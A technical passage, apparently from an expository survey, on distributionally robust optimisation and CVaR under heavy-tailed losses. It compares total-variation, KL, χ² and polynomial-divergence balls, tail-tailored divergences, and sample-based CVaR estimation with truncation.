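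For CVaR, apply the same steps to the excess (L − t)₊ over a non-negative threshold t. The excess is never larger than L, so its mean also rises by at most M^(1/p) · r^(1 − 1/p). The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula divides the mean excess by α. Taking t to be the VaR under P gives

CVaR under Q ≤ CVaR under P + M^(1/p) · r^(1 − 1/p) / α.

Mulumudi and colleagues prove a bound that holds for all models in a class at once, with the same power of r and the same factor 1/α. They write p as 1 + λ, so their exponent λ/(1 + λ) equals 1 − 1/p. Their constant is 2.8 times the one here at p = 2 and 10.7 times at p = 1.2. They also state that the dependence on the total variation distance cannot be improved without stronger assumptions about the tail.

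A simple example confirms this. Let the loss be zero under P, and let Q move probability r to an outcome with loss (M/r)^(1/p). Then E_Q[Lᵖ] is exactly M, and the mean under Q is r·(M/r)^(1/p), which equals the bound. If r is at most α, the new outcome falls entirely within the worst α share, so CVaR under Q is the mean divided by α, which also equals its bound. The values for M = 1, r = 0.01 and α = 0.05 are as follows.

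| p | Loss at the new outcome | Mean under Q | CVaR under Q | Factor by which r must shrink to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 46.4 | 0.46 | 9.3 | 64 |
| 1.5 | 21.5 | 0.22 | 4.3 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

In every row, CVaR is zero under P, and the two distributions differ on one per cent of outcomes. The last column matters most to anyone hoping to improve the guarantee by collecting data or monitoring the system more closely. Halving the bound requires a radius four times smaller when the variance is finite, and 64 times smaller when p = 1.2.

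If r is larger than α, the bound from the previous section is tighter. It gives a CVaR under Q of at most (M/α)^(1/p), whatever the radius.

The bound adds the same amount for every model, so it doesn't change their ranking, and minimising it is the same as ordinary training, or ordinary CVaR training. The bound does give a guarantee for the trained model. Let D be the largest possible change in the objective, and suppose that the moment bound holds under both P and Q for every model in the class. Then the best model under P is at most 2D worse under Q than the best model for Q. This is because the first model's objective rises by at most D from P to Q, and the second model's objective is at most D higher under P than under Q. With the numbers in the table, 2D for CVaR is 4 at p = 2 and 18.6 at p = 1.2.

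### What the bound asks of unseen data

The bound on the increase uses the moment under Q, not P, so a precise estimate of E_P[Lᵖ] from training data does not supply M. Readers can easily miss this in Mulumudi and colleagues' paper because the proposition cites only the general moment assumption. The requirement that the changed distribution have similar moment control appears in the text before it.

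One way to judge a proposed M is to work out how large a mean loss it allows for a group of a given size. A group that makes up a share β of the unseen data can have a mean loss of at most (M/β)^(1/p), by the same argument as for the new part of Q. In the running example, E_P[L^1.5] is 4. Suppose M is twice that, or 8. Then a group with 1% of the unseen data has a mean loss of at most 86, and a group with 0.01% has one of at most 1,857. Someone who knows the application can ask whether a new kind of failure could affect one case in a hundred with a mean loss above 86. If it could, M is too small.

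With M = 8 and r = 0.01, the bound on the mean is 2.86, up from 2 under P. Moving the lowest one per cent of losses to 54 uses up the whole allowance and gives a mean of 2.53, which is fairly close to the bound. At p = 2, even P itself would not satisfy the moment bound for any finite M.

The assumption is easiest to defend when the unseen data contain the same kinds of cases as the training data in different proportions. If no case becomes more than c times as likely, then E_Q[Lᵖ] is at most c·E_P[Lᵖ], so the training moment supplies M. With c = 2 in the running example, M is 8. But the limit on the density ratio directly gives a tighter bound on the mean. With c = 2, the probability that Q adds to any case is at most that case's probability under P, so the added probability contributes at most what the top one per cent of losses contribute under P, which is 0.2. The mean is therefore at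 most 2.2, compared with 2.86 under the moment bound.

A moment bound is harder to justify for new kinds of cases. If the loss is the squared error of a prediction, bounding its moment of order 1.5 means bounding the third absolute moment of the error, and the bound must hold in every environment where the model may run. A mistake in units that makes one input in a thousand a thousand times too large can multiply the squared error on that input by a million, and the mean loss by about a thousand. An attacker who chooses inputs to cause damage has every reason to exceed M. In such cases a hard limit on the loss is more reliable, if the system can enforce one, for instance by rejecting implausible inputs or handing them to a person.

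M must also cover every model under consideration, including poor ones. In linear regression, larger coefficients can produce arbitrarily large errors on the same inputs, so no finite M covers all coefficient vectors. A finite M requires a limit on the coefficients, and the value of M depends on that limit.

### Resilience

A condition called resilience can replace the moment bound. It comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that remain accurate when some data are bad. A distribution is resilient if deleting any share of it up to r and rescaling the rest changes its mean by at most a small amount ρ. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt developed a general theory of robust estimation around this idea.

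If P and Q are within total-variation distance r and both are resilient, their means differ by at most 2ρ. The part they share, rescaled to a total of one, is a distribution that can be obtained from either P or Q by deleting at most a share r of the probability. Its mean is therefore within ρ of both means. The argument fails if only P is resilient, because deleting one per cent of catastrophic outcomes from Q can change its mean by any amount.

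A bound M on the moment of order p makes a non-negative loss resilient with ρ = M^(1/p) · r^(1 − 1/p) / (1 − r), so ρ shrinks with the same power of r as before. Resilience can also hold at a better rate than the finite moments imply. In the running example, deleting the highest losses changes the mean most. Deleting the top share r lowers the mean by 2√r/(1 + √r), which is 0.18 at r = 0.01. This drop shrinks like √r, the rate that a finite second moment would give, even though the second moment is infinite.

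For power-law losses, bounding the tail directly can therefore give a tighter limit on the mean. If Q(L > x) is at most c/x² for every Q in the set and every x > 0, the new part of Q adds at most 2√(c·r) to the mean. With r = 0.01 and c = 2, which allows tails twice as heavy as in the running example, this is 0.28, compared with 0.86 under the moment bound with p = 1.5 and M = 8.

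## Which divergence balls keep the worst case finite, and for which tails?

KL, χ² and the polynomial divergences penalise large density ratios more heavily than total variation does. This heavier penalty can keep the worst-case mean of an unbounded loss finite, but only if the loss has a light enough tail under the nominal distribution P. How light the tail must be depends on how fast φ grows.

### The dual formula and the finiteness rule

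The rule uses the conjugate of φ, which is the function

φ*(y) = sup over s ≥ 0 of { y·s − φ(s) }.

We can interpret y as the opponent's gain per unit of density ratio at some outcome, and φ(s) as the penalty for setting the ratio there to s. The conjugate is then the largest gain the opponent can achieve after subtracting the penalty. If φ grows slowly, high ratios incur small penalties and the conjugate grows fast.

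By definition, y·s ≤ φ(s) + φ*(y) for every s ≥ 0 and every y. Take any Q in the ball, with density ratio w. Put s = w and y = (L − t)/c, where t is any number and c is any positive number, then multiply by c and average under P. Since w averages one and E_P[φ(w)] is at most r,

E_Q[L] ≤ t + c·r + c·E_P[φ*((L − t)/c)].

Minimising the right-hand side over t and c gives the exact worst-case mean. Jin and colleagues credit Breuer and Csiszár (2016) with the dual for expected values and extend it to CVaR and several other risk measures.

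For a loss with no upper limit, the worst-case mean is therefore finite if and only if E_P[φ*((L − t)/c)] is finite for some t and some c > 0. The radius r appears only in the term c·r, which is always finite, so a worst case that is infinite at radius 1 is also infinite at radius 0.001.

For a non-negative loss, the same rule covers CVaR, because CVaR is never below the mean or above the mean divided by α.

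| Ball | φ*(y) for y ≥ 0 | What must be finite under P |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 1/α (the CVaR set) | y/α | the mean |
| Polynomial, degree k > 1 | ((1 + (k − 1)·y)^(k/(k−1)) − 1)/k | the moment of order k/(k − 1) |
| χ² | y + y²/4 | the second moment |
| KL | eʸ − 1 | E[exp(L/c)] for some c > 0 |
| Total variation | infinite for y > ½ | the largest loss |

Total variation is not the only divergence that makes the worst case infinite for every unbounded loss. The same happens whenever φ(s)/s has a finite limit as s → ∞. If the opponent raises an event's probability from p to q, the event contributes p·φ(q/p) to the divergence. This tends to q times the limit as p shrinks, so it stays bounded however rare the event is. Jin and colleagues list several such divergences, including Burg entropy, with φ(s) = −log s + s − 1, and the polynomial divergences of degree below 1. They also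 list one with φ(s) = (s − 1)²/s, which they call the χ²-distance. They call the χ²-divergence in the table "modified", so the name χ² alone is not enough to tell whether the worst case is finite.

Whether φ grows faster than linearly matters even when the loss is bounded. Li (2026) shows in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences* that a single sample size is enough to estimate the worst-case mean of a bounded loss over the restricted ball for every P if and only if φ grows faster than linearly. For total variation, take a loss that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The worst-case mean is p + r if p is positive, however small, and 0 if p is zero. A sample of 1/(2p) or fewer observations has at least an even chance of containing only zeros, which makes it identical to a sample drawn with p = 0.

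### Why the order is k/(k − 1)

For polynomial divergences, a shorter derivation explains the moment in the table. Averaging φ(w) and using E_P[w] = 1 turns the condition E_P[φ(w)] ≤ r into

E_P[wᵏ] ≤ 1 + k(k − 1)·r.

So the ball limits the k-norm of the weights. Hölder's inequality pairs a k-norm with a p-norm for p = k/(k − 1). Applied to the excess loss over a threshold t, it gives an upper bound for every t, and the best t attains the worst-case mean:

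worst-case mean = inf over t of { t + (1 + k(k − 1)·r)^(1/k) · ‖(L − t)₊‖ₚ }.

The required moment is of order 3 at k = 1.5, 2 at k = 2, 1.5 at k = 3 and 1.1 at k = 11. As k falls towards 1 and the divergence approaches KL, the order grows without limit, consistent with KL requiring an exponential moment. If k and the radius instead grow together so that the factor in front of the norm stays at 1/α, the p-norm tends to the ordinary mean of the excess. The expression then becomes the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula for CVaR, which requires only a finite mean. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer describe this limiting case in *What's in a ball?* (2015).

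For χ² with a finite variance and a small enough radius, the worst-case mean has a simpler form:

worst-case mean = E_P[L] + √(r · Var(L)).

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that no Q in the ball can exceed this bound. The opponent reaches it by making the density ratio an affine function of the loss, provided the ratio is never negative.

### The running example under three divergences

By the rule, the running loss has an infinite worst case under KL, because exp(x/c) grows faster than 2/x³ falls for any c, and under χ², because the second moment is infinite. The worst case is finite under the divergence of degree 3, which needs only a finite moment of order 1.5, and this loss has one. At radius 0.01, the worst-case mean under that divergence is 2.36, compared with 2 under P.

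Neither the KL ball nor the χ² ball keeps the worst case finite here, but with a cap B on the loss, the worst case grows at very different rates for the two balls as B increases. The table uses a χ² radius of 0.02 because χ² divergence is twice as large as the others for small changes in the distribution.

| Cap B | KL, r = 0.01 | χ², r = 0.02 | Degree 3, r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
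| 1,000,000 | 529 | 2.70 | 2.36 |
| 1,000,000,000 | about 310,000 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| none | infinite | infinite | 2.36 |

Under KL, the worst case grows almost in proportion to the cap B, nearly as fast as under total variation. Under χ², it grows like the square root of log B. The χ² worst case therefore still has no finite limit as B increases, but it grows slowly enough to be usable for anyone who can justify a cap of a billion.

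That is partly luck, because the running example is exactly on the boundary for χ². With a tail index of 1.5 and the same radius, the mean under P is 3, but the χ² worst case rises from about 12 at a cap of a million to about 53 at a cap of a billion.

### How an infinite mean fits inside a small KL ball

One can check KL's failure without the dual. Let G be the distribution with density 1/x² for x ≥ 1, whose mean is infinite. Its density ratio to P is

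(1/x²) / (2/x³) = x/2.

The KL divergence of G from P is the average of ln(x/2) under G. The average of ln x under G is 1, so the divergence is 1 − ln 2, or about 0.307. A distribution with an infinite mean can therefore have a moderate, finite divergence from P.

Mixing a small share ε of G into P gives a distribution closer to P, but its mean is still infinite for any positive ε. Because φ is convex, the divergence of the mixture from P is at most 0.307·ε, and the exact value is much smaller. A mixture with 0.33% of G has a divergence of about 0.000016, far inside a ball of radius 0.001, and even one with 3% of G fits. Ordinary amounts of data would not reveal the change, as with the infinite-mean mixture that the CVaR set excludes, so only an outside reason to believe the mean is finite can rule out the mixture.

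The χ² ball excludes these mixtures because the square of x/2 has an infinite average under P. It does contain some distributions with slightly lighter tails whose mean is still infinite. For example, if the density is proportional to 1/(x²·log x) for large x, the squared density ratio has a finite average under P.

### What else the balls contain

For any divergence, and any Q at a finite distance from P, mixing a small enough share of Q into P gives a distribution as close to P as one likes. If Q has the heavier tail, the mixture's tail is that of Q, scaled down by a constant. Kruse and colleagues prove a result of this kind for the divergences they study, showing that a small ball allows tails as heavy as a large one does. The choice of radius limits how much probability the far tail can gain, but only the choice of φ limits how slowly the tail can fall.

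They then work out which tails each ball allows. For KL, let f be the density of P and suppose Q has finite entropy. The divergence is finite exactly when the average of −log f(L) under Q is finite. If P is normal, −log f grows like x², so Q needs a finite second moment. If P is exponential, Q needs only a finite mean.

When P is light-tailed, the worst-case mean over a KL ball is finite even though the ball contains heavy-tailed distributions. For an exponential loss with mean 1 and a KL radius of 0.01, the ball includes mixtures that give a small weight to a power law with tail index arbitrarily close to 1, yet the worst-case mean is only 1.15. This is close to ideal for light-tailed models, because the set also covers serious errors about the tail.

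When the tail of P falls more slowly than an exponential, every KL ball around P, however small, contains distributions with infinite means. For a lognormal loss (one whose logarithm is normal), −log f grows like (log x)², and for a power law it grows like log x. Both grow more slowly than x, so Q can meet the condition without having a finite mean. Kruse and colleagues note that Glasserman and Xu had hinted at this problem in 2014 and had proposed polynomial divergences for heavy-tailed models.

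Polynomial divergences work well for power laws. Around a power law with tail index a, the ball of degree k contains power laws with tail index above

a·(k − 1)/k.

When a = 2 and k = 3, this limit is 4/3, so the ball includes distributions with noticeably heavier tails than the nominal one, all with finite means.

For lognormal models, Kruse and colleagues find polynomial divergences too restrictive. The lognormal distributions in the ball have a log-variance (the variance of log L) less than k/(k − 1) times the nominal one, or less than twice the nominal one for χ², and the ball contains no power laws. Around a normal model, the ball admits normal distributions with somewhat larger variances but nothing with an exponential tail. Jin and colleagues give a similar example with Weibull distributions, whose tails fall like exp(−xˢ) for some shape s. A polynomial ball around a Weibull model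 excludes every Weibull distribution with a smaller shape, however small the difference.

This exclusion matters because lognormal and power-law tails are hard to tell apart in a limited sample, as Kruse and colleagues stress, citing Clauset et al. (2009). An analyst who fits a lognormal model and uses a χ² ball gets a finite worst case at every radius. But if the losses follow a power law, no such ball contains the true distribution, however large its radius, so a finite worst case doesn't show that the ball was well chosen.

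### The finiteness table for robust CVaR

Jin and colleagues tabulate which combinations of divergence and nominal model keep the worst-case CVaR finite. Their table has three rows:

| Divergence | Normal | Weibull | Lognormal | Pareto (power law) | Student t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | finite | depends | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Polynomial, degree above 1 | finite | finite | finite | depends | depends |
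| Polynomial, degree between 0 and 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The entries marked "depends" follow from the finiteness rule. For KL and a Weibull model with shape s, the worst case is finite if s is at least 1 and infinite if s is below 1, because exp(x/c) then grows faster than exp(−xˢ) decays. For a polynomial divergence and a Pareto model with tail index a, the worst case is finite if k/(k − 1) is less than a. The same condition applies to a Student t model with a degrees of freedom, which also has tail index a.

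The table does not depend on α. CVaR at a small tail fraction multiplies the excess loss by a large constant, but the constant c in the rule can absorb that factor. Risk measures that grow faster with the loss do change the results. The entropic risk measure, (1/γ)·log E[exp(γL)] for some γ > 0, is finite for a normal loss, but Jin and colleagues show that its worst case over a KL ball around the normal distribution is infinite. This is because the rule must now hold for one exponential inside another, and no normal tail falls fast enough for that.

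Whether a divergence ball keeps the worst case finite depends on the objective as well as the nominal distribution. If the nominal loss is exponential with a rate between γ and 2γ, its entropic risk is finite. But a χ² ball of any radius around it contains losses whose tails decay at a rate below γ, so the worst-case entropic risk is infinite. The worst-case CVaR over the same ball is finite.

### Divergences built for a particular tail

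For lognormal and heavy-tailed Weibull models, KL balls admit too many distributions and polynomial-divergence balls too few. One remedy is to truncate the nominal distribution at some high level, but Kruse and colleagues object that the level is always somewhat arbitrary. The KL column in the running example shows how much such a choice can matter.

They instead construct a φ between the two, aiming for a ball that admits distributions with a finite moment of order θ, for some θ above 1, and excludes those without one. If Q has a much heavier tail than P, the density ratio of Q to P behaves roughly like 1/f(x) far out. They therefore choose φ so that φ(s)/s, at s = 1/f(x), grows like x to the power θ. The divergence of Q from P then behaves like the moment of order θ under Q, at least in the tail.

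For a lognormal model with log-variance ½, this recipe gives a φ that grows like s·exp(θ·√(log s)). At a density ratio of one million, the penalty per unit of probability, φ(s)/s, is about 13 under KL, about 1,700 (up to a constant factor) under the tailored divergence with θ = 2, and about a million under χ². The recipe also recovers KL from an exponential model with θ = 1 and a polynomial divergence from a power-law model.

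Kruse and colleagues prove that the worst-case mean is finite for lognormal and heavy-tailed Weibull models whenever θ is above 1. The worst-case distribution has much the same kind of tail as the nominal one, although the ball contains power laws. For a lognormal model, the leading term in the exponent is multiplied by 1 − 1/θ², which at θ = 2 corresponds to a log-variance one third larger. Their example is a Weibull model of solar particle events with a fitted shape of about 0.4, so the KL worst case is infinite.

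Jin and colleagues start from the conjugate. They choose φ* directly, so that it grows as fast as the finiteness rule allows for the given nominal tail but no faster, and then recover φ from it. This gives an explicit formula for φ*, which the dual needs for computation. For a lognormal model whose log has standard deviation σ, their conjugate grows like

y · exp( (log y)² / (2σ²d²) ), with d > 1,

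while the nominal density falls like exp(−(log x)²/(2σ²)). Since d is above 1, the density wins and the expectation is finite.

The parameter d plays the role of θ. Under mild regularity conditions, every loss distribution with a finite moment of order d has a finite divergence from P, so any ball contains a mixture of P with a small enough share of that distribution. Distributions with a power-law tail of index between 1 and d have an infinite divergence. At d = 2, the ball can therefore contain distributions with tail indices above 2 but none with an index of 1.5. Lowering d towards 1 admits heavier tails, all with finite means.

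In one test, they hedge a call option by trading the underlying share at regular intervals, with transaction costs. The loss is the absolute hedging error at the end of the year. The model assumes lognormal share prices, and the error is at most a constant multiple of one plus the sum of these prices, so a lognormal divergence suits it. With d = 2, a radius of 0.1 and 8,000 simulated errors per trading frequency, they compare CVaR at α = 0.05 with its worst case. The best frequency rises from about 100 trades a year under the nominal model to about 220 under the worst case, and the reported risk is much higher.

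Unlike the standard divergences, this construction requires the analyst to know the type of tail and its main parameter before choosing the set, because the formula for φ* contains σ. If the nominal losses have a log standard deviation of σ′ instead of σ, the worst-case mean is still finite as long as σ′ is below σ·d. But if the nominal model is itself a power law, the conjugate grows too fast and the worst case is infinite at every radius, even though a ball centred on a lognormal model can include power laws as alternatives.

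### How much heavier the tail becomes

A finite worst case may still be too large to use. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, calculate the largest probability of a loss above x under any distribution in the ball, for large x and a power-law nominal model.

Let p be the nominal probability of a loss above x. The opponent does best by multiplying p by a constant b and shrinking all other probabilities slightly. When p is small, nearly all of the divergence comes from the event, so p·φ(b) is close to r. For χ² this gives b ≈ √(r/p), so the worst-case probability b·p is about √(r·p). For a divergence of degree k, it is proportional to p^(1 − 1/k).

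If p falls like x⁻ᵃ, the worst-case probability falls like x to the power −a·(k − 1)/k. The ball therefore multiplies the tail index by (k − 1)/k, which is one half for χ². Kruse and colleagues found the same limit by studying which distributions the ball contains. The radius affects only the constant factor. Under KL, the worst-case probability falls like r/(a·log x), which is slower than any power of x. For the running loss, with the same radii as before, the probabilities per million are as follows.

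| Set | Loss above 1,000 | Loss above 1,000,000 | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| P alone | 1 | 0.000001 | 2 |
| Degree 3 | 39 | 0.0039 | 4/3 |
| χ² | 142 | 0.14 | 1 |
| KL | 1,572 | 524 | none |

The opponent chooses a new Q for each x, so these figures come from different distributions. The Q that puts the most probability above 1,000 is not the one that puts the most above a million. The curve of worst-case probabilities is therefore the upper envelope of all the tails in the ball.

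Birghila and colleagues apply their bounds to 2,167 Danish fire insurance claims from 1980 to 1990. They fit a power-law tail to the largest 5% and estimate its index at 2.03, almost the same as in the running example. They use a polynomial divergence of degree 2.86 with an estimated radius of 0.01. The degree makes the worst-case tail index match the heavy end of the 95% confidence interval for the fitted index. The worst-case tail is only slightly more conservative than the standard statistical confidence intervals, and they take this as a sign that the fitted model is good.

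At their estimated index of 2.03, the second moment is finite, and so is the worst-case mean over a χ² ball. But their choice of degree implies a confidence interval for the index from about 1.3 to 4.4, so eleven years of claims are not enough to determine whether the χ² worst case is finite. The same is true for degree 2.86, which requires a finite moment of order 1.54.

A heavier tail matters most for CVaR at small tail fractions α. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* proves that, for heavy-tailed models, worst-case CVaR over a polynomial-divergence ball grows as a higher power of 1/α than CVaR under P. In the running example, CVaR under P grows like (1/α)^(1/2), and the worst case over a degree-3 ball grows like (1/α)^(3/4). At radius 0.01, the worst case is about 1,300 when α = 0.0001, compared with 200 under P, and about 42,000 when α = 0.000001,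 compared with 2,000. A regulator who set capital requirements by the worst case would demand 21 times the nominal amount at α = 0.000001, and the ratio keeps rising as α falls.

### Protection against heavier tails has to be paid for

That paper treats the inflation as a defect of the set. It proposes a φ that grows faster than any power, and a nominal tail extrapolated from less extreme data using extreme value theory, the statistics of very large observations. The ball then contains no distribution with a heavier tail than the nominal one. For example, if φ grows exponentially, its conjugate grows only like y·log y, and the worst-case mean is finite whenever E[L·log L] is finite. Kruse and colleagues and Jin and colleagues instead want a set that admits heavier tails.

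Both positions face the same trade-off. A slower-growing φ admits heavier tails into the ball, but its conjugate φ* grows faster and so requires more finite moments of the nominal loss. No choice of φ avoids this, because the growth of φ determines the growth of φ*.

The trade-off is easy to calculate for power laws. Suppose the nominal tail index is a and the analyst wants protection against tails with an index as low as b, where b is between 1 and a. The degree must be above a/(a − 1) for the worst-case mean to be finite, and below a/(a − b) for the ball to contain those tails. With a = 2 and b = 1.5, any degree between 2 and 4 works. A suitable degree always exists in theory because b is above 1.

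Choosing the degree this way requires knowing the nominal tail index a. If the analyst knows only that a is between 1.5 and 3, the degree must be above 3 to guarantee a finite worst case. With degree 4 and a true nominal index of 3, the ball contains only tails with an index above 2.25. A χ² ball would have covered tails down to 1.5, but its worst case would have been infinite if the nominal index had been 2 or less. An analyst who knows less about the nominal tail can therefore protect against fewer heavier tails while keeping the worst case finite.

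## How accurately can CVaR be learned from a heavy-tailed sample?

The CVaR set needs no choice of φ, and its worst case for the true distribution is finite whenever the mean is. But a training run has only n losses from which to estimate CVaR. The usual estimate, called the plain estimate below, is the average of the worst αn losses in the sample. It equals the Rockafellar-Uryasev minimum with a sample average in place of the expectation. Its error relative to the true CVaR depends on more than the first moment.

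### Only about αn losses count

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.025, the plain estimate averages the 25 largest losses. The other 975 only help determine where the worst 2.5% begins.

In the running example, the CVaR estimate from a thousand observations is no more accurate, in relative terms, than an estimate of the mean from 25. Let s be the 26th largest loss. Given s, the 25 larger losses are independent draws of L conditional on L > s. Divided by s, they follow the original distribution, since P(L > s·x given L > s) = 1/x². The plain estimate is therefore s times the average of 25 independent draws of L. The factor s, which estimates the VaR, is typically off by about 10%. The average estimates a mean of 2 from 25 draws with infinite variance. If the tail fraction is ten times smaller, the same relative accuracy takes about ten times as much data.

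The accuracy of the sample threshold also depends on αn. *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails* (Holland and Haress, 2020) proves that the sample threshold lies between the VaR at 2α and the VaR at α/2 with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−3αn/14). With αn = 25, the guaranteed probability is 0.99, and the range in the running example is 4.5 to 8.9. With αn = 5, the guaranteed probability is only 0.31.

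If the form of the distribution is known, every observation can help estimate the CVaR, but most guarantees assume much less. For a normal loss, the mean and standard deviation determine the CVaR, as Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019) point out in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*. For a loss known to follow a power law from 1 upwards, only the tail index has to be estimated. In the running example, 1,000 observations would then give the CVaR to within about 9%.

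### From bounded losses to infinite variance

Suppose first that losses lie between 0 and B. The excess over the VaR is positive with probability at most α and never exceeds B, so its variance is at most αB². Averaging the excess over n observations and dividing by α gives a standard error of at most B/√(αn), as if the sample had only αn points.

If losses have no upper limit, a guarantee requires an assumption about their tail. Prashanth and colleagues study the plain estimate, assuming that losses are light-tailed, meaning they have a finite exponential moment, and that their distribution function is continuous and strictly increasing. If the guarantee may fail with probability δ, their bound on the error grows like √(log(1/δ)/n)/α for moderate errors and like log(1/δ)/(αn) for very large ones, so making δ a thousand times smaller increases the bound only a little.

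Holland and Haress change the estimator and require only a finite variance and a condition on the distribution near the VaR. They use half of the data to set a threshold. In the other half, they replace every loss below the threshold with zero, estimate the mean of the result with a method that resists outliers, and divide by α. Because the threshold comes from separate data, the values in the second half are independent given the threshold, so existing theorems on robust mean estimation apply. The error is again of order √(log(1/δ)/n)/α. For training, they run stochastic gradient descent several times in parallel and keep the candidate with the lowest robust CVaR estimate.

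Their theorem just misses the running example, whose variance is infinite. Mulumudi and colleagues assume only that E[L^(1+λ)] is at most M for some λ between 0 and 1. The error then shrinks like

M^(1/(1+λ)) · n^(−λ/(1+λ)) / α.

When training chooses from an infinite class of models, d·log n/n replaces 1/n in the rate, where d measures how rich the class is. For data whose dependence fades exponentially, the stated rate is similar, with n/log n in place of n.

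The exponent is the same as in the total variation bound, so halving the error takes 4 times as much data at λ = 1, 8 times at λ = 0.5 and 64 times at λ = 0.2. Reducing it tenfold takes 100, 1,000 and a million times as much. The running example is close to the favourable case of λ = 1, since every λ below 1 is allowed and the typical error shrinks like √(log n/n).

| Assumption | Estimator | Error shrinks like | Growth as δ falls |
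|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at most B | plain | B/√(αn) | √log(1/δ) |
| Light tail | plain | 1/(α√n) | √log(1/δ), later log(1/δ) |
| Finite variance | robust mean above a threshold | 1/(α√n) | √log(1/δ) |
| Finite moment of order 1 + λ | truncated | n^(−λ/(1+λ))/α | at most log(1/δ) |
| Finite moment of order 1 + λ | plain | n^(−λ/(1+λ))/α | (1/δ)^(1/(1+λ)) |

### Why no estimator can beat the rate

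The example that showed the total variation bound to be exact also rules out a faster rate here. The loss is always zero under one distribution. Under the other, it equals (M·n)^(1/(1+λ)) with probability 1/n and is zero otherwise. If 1/n is at most α, the CVaR under the second distribution equals the rate above.

Under the second distribution, about 37% of samples contain only zeros. An estimator must give the same answer for these as for a sample from the first distribution, so for one of the two distributions it must be wrong by at least half the difference between their CVaRs. For M = 4, λ = 0.5, n = 1,000 and α = 0.025, the rare loss is 252 and the CVaR is 10.1, which no method can reliably distinguish from zero at this sample size.

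Mulumudi and colleagues extend the idea to a choice among N models. They spread a probability of order (log N)/n over several kinds of rare failure. Each model fails on half of them, and under each distribution one model's failures are slightly rarer than the other models'. A sample contains too few failures to identify that model. Their lower bound on the expected excess CVaR has the same power of n and factor 1/α, with (log N)/n in place of 1/n.

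### What one very large loss does to the plain estimate

The table's last row depends on δ differently from the others. In a sample of 1,000 losses from the running example, the largest has a 50% chance of exceeding 38 and a 1% chance of exceeding 315. With α = 0.025, the estimate averages the 25 largest losses, so a loss of 315 contributes 12.6, as much as the entire true CVaR. In one sample in 10,000, the largest loss exceeds 3,162 and contributes more than 126.

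In the running example, the largest of n losses exceeds √(n/δ) with probability about δ, and a loss of that size contributes about 1/(α·√(n·δ)) to the CVaR estimate. Making δ a hundred times smaller multiplies this contribution by ten. For losses with a bounded moment of order 1 + λ, the error of the plain estimate can grow like (1/δ)^(1/(1+λ)), and a standard moment inequality shows that it grows no faster.

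Theorem 3.1 of Mulumudi and colleagues conflicts with this. It concerns the plain estimate and bounds its overestimate by

(2/α) · M^(1/(1+λ)) · (log(2/δ)/n)^(λ/(1+λ)),

with probability at least 1 − δ. As written, the statement is false. Take M = 4, λ = 0.5, n = 1,000, α = 0.025 and δ = 0.001. Let the loss be 15,874 with probability two in a million and zero otherwise, so that E[L^1.5] is 4 and the true CVaR is 1.3. About one sample in 500 contains the large loss, and the plain estimate is then at least 635. The theorem says that the estimate exceeds the true CVaR by more than 39.6 in at most one sample in 1,000.

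The logarithm enters in the appendix, where the proof splits the losses at a high threshold and derives an error with the factor (1/δ)^(1/(1+λ)). It then replaces this with the logarithmic bound by appeal to "known results". The paper describes the proposition as adapted from work by Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi (2015) on training with heavy-tailed losses. A slip by Prashanth and colleagues may have added to the confusion. Their heavy-tailed theorem refers by number to the formula for the plain estimate, although their abstract and the surrounding text make clear that they mean a truncated one.

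Much of the 2026 result still holds. The lower bound does not depend on the faulty step, and at any fixed δ the plain estimate still has the stated rate in n. Large underestimates are much rarer than large overestimates, because a non-negative loss can't pull an average far down. The logarithm is correct for underestimates, up to constants. Overestimates still matter in training, since one very large loss can make the best model look bad.

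### Truncation: where to cut

Truncation limits how much any single loss can contribute to the estimate. One version clips each loss at a cut-off B, and another discards losses above B. Both lower the estimate on average but also reduce its variance.

Clipping the running loss at B lowers its CVaR at α = 0.025 by 40/B. The next table gives this bias, the standard error, and the root-mean-square error that combines them, all with the threshold fixed at the true VaR.

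| Cut-off B | Bias | Standard error, n = 1,000 | Combined, n = 1,000 | Combined, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.33 | 1.56 | 2.05 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 2.41 | 2.44 | 0.47 |
| 300 | 0.13 | 3.03 | 3.03 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 4.51 | 4.51 | 0.45 |
| none | 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Of these cut-offs, 30 is best for a thousand observations and 300 for a hundred thousand. A fixed cut-off eventually does harm as the sample grows, because more data reduce the variance but not the bias. At least by this measure, setting the cut-off too high increases the error much less here than setting it too low. However, a higher cut-off can make rare errors larger, since at n = 1,000 a single loss can contribute B/25 to the estimate.

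The general rule comes from balancing two bounds. Up to constants, clipping lowers CVaR by at most M/(α·B^λ), and the clipped loss has variance at most M·B^(1−λ). The bias and the standard error are of the same order when

B = (M·n)^(1/(1+λ)).

At this cut-off both are of order M^(1/(1+λ)) · n^(−λ/(1+λ))/α, and so is the most that a single loss can contribute, B/(αn). Mulumudi and colleagues prove a bound for models trained with this cut-off, with a further term for the richness of the class. The factor that depends on confidence is

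1/λ + √(8·log(1/δ)) + (2/3)·log(1/δ).

At λ = 0.5, it rises from 14 to 22 as δ falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. The same change in δ can multiply the plain estimate's error by 100.

Prashanth and colleagues instead discard losses above a cut-off, which is (M·i/log(1/δ))^(1/(1+λ)) for the i-th observation and so rises as data arrive. With M = 4, λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, it reaches 91 at the thousandth observation. For the first 18 observations, it is below the VaR of the running example, so these observations contribute nothing to the estimate. The user has to fix both M and δ in advance, and changing the confidence level changes the estimator.

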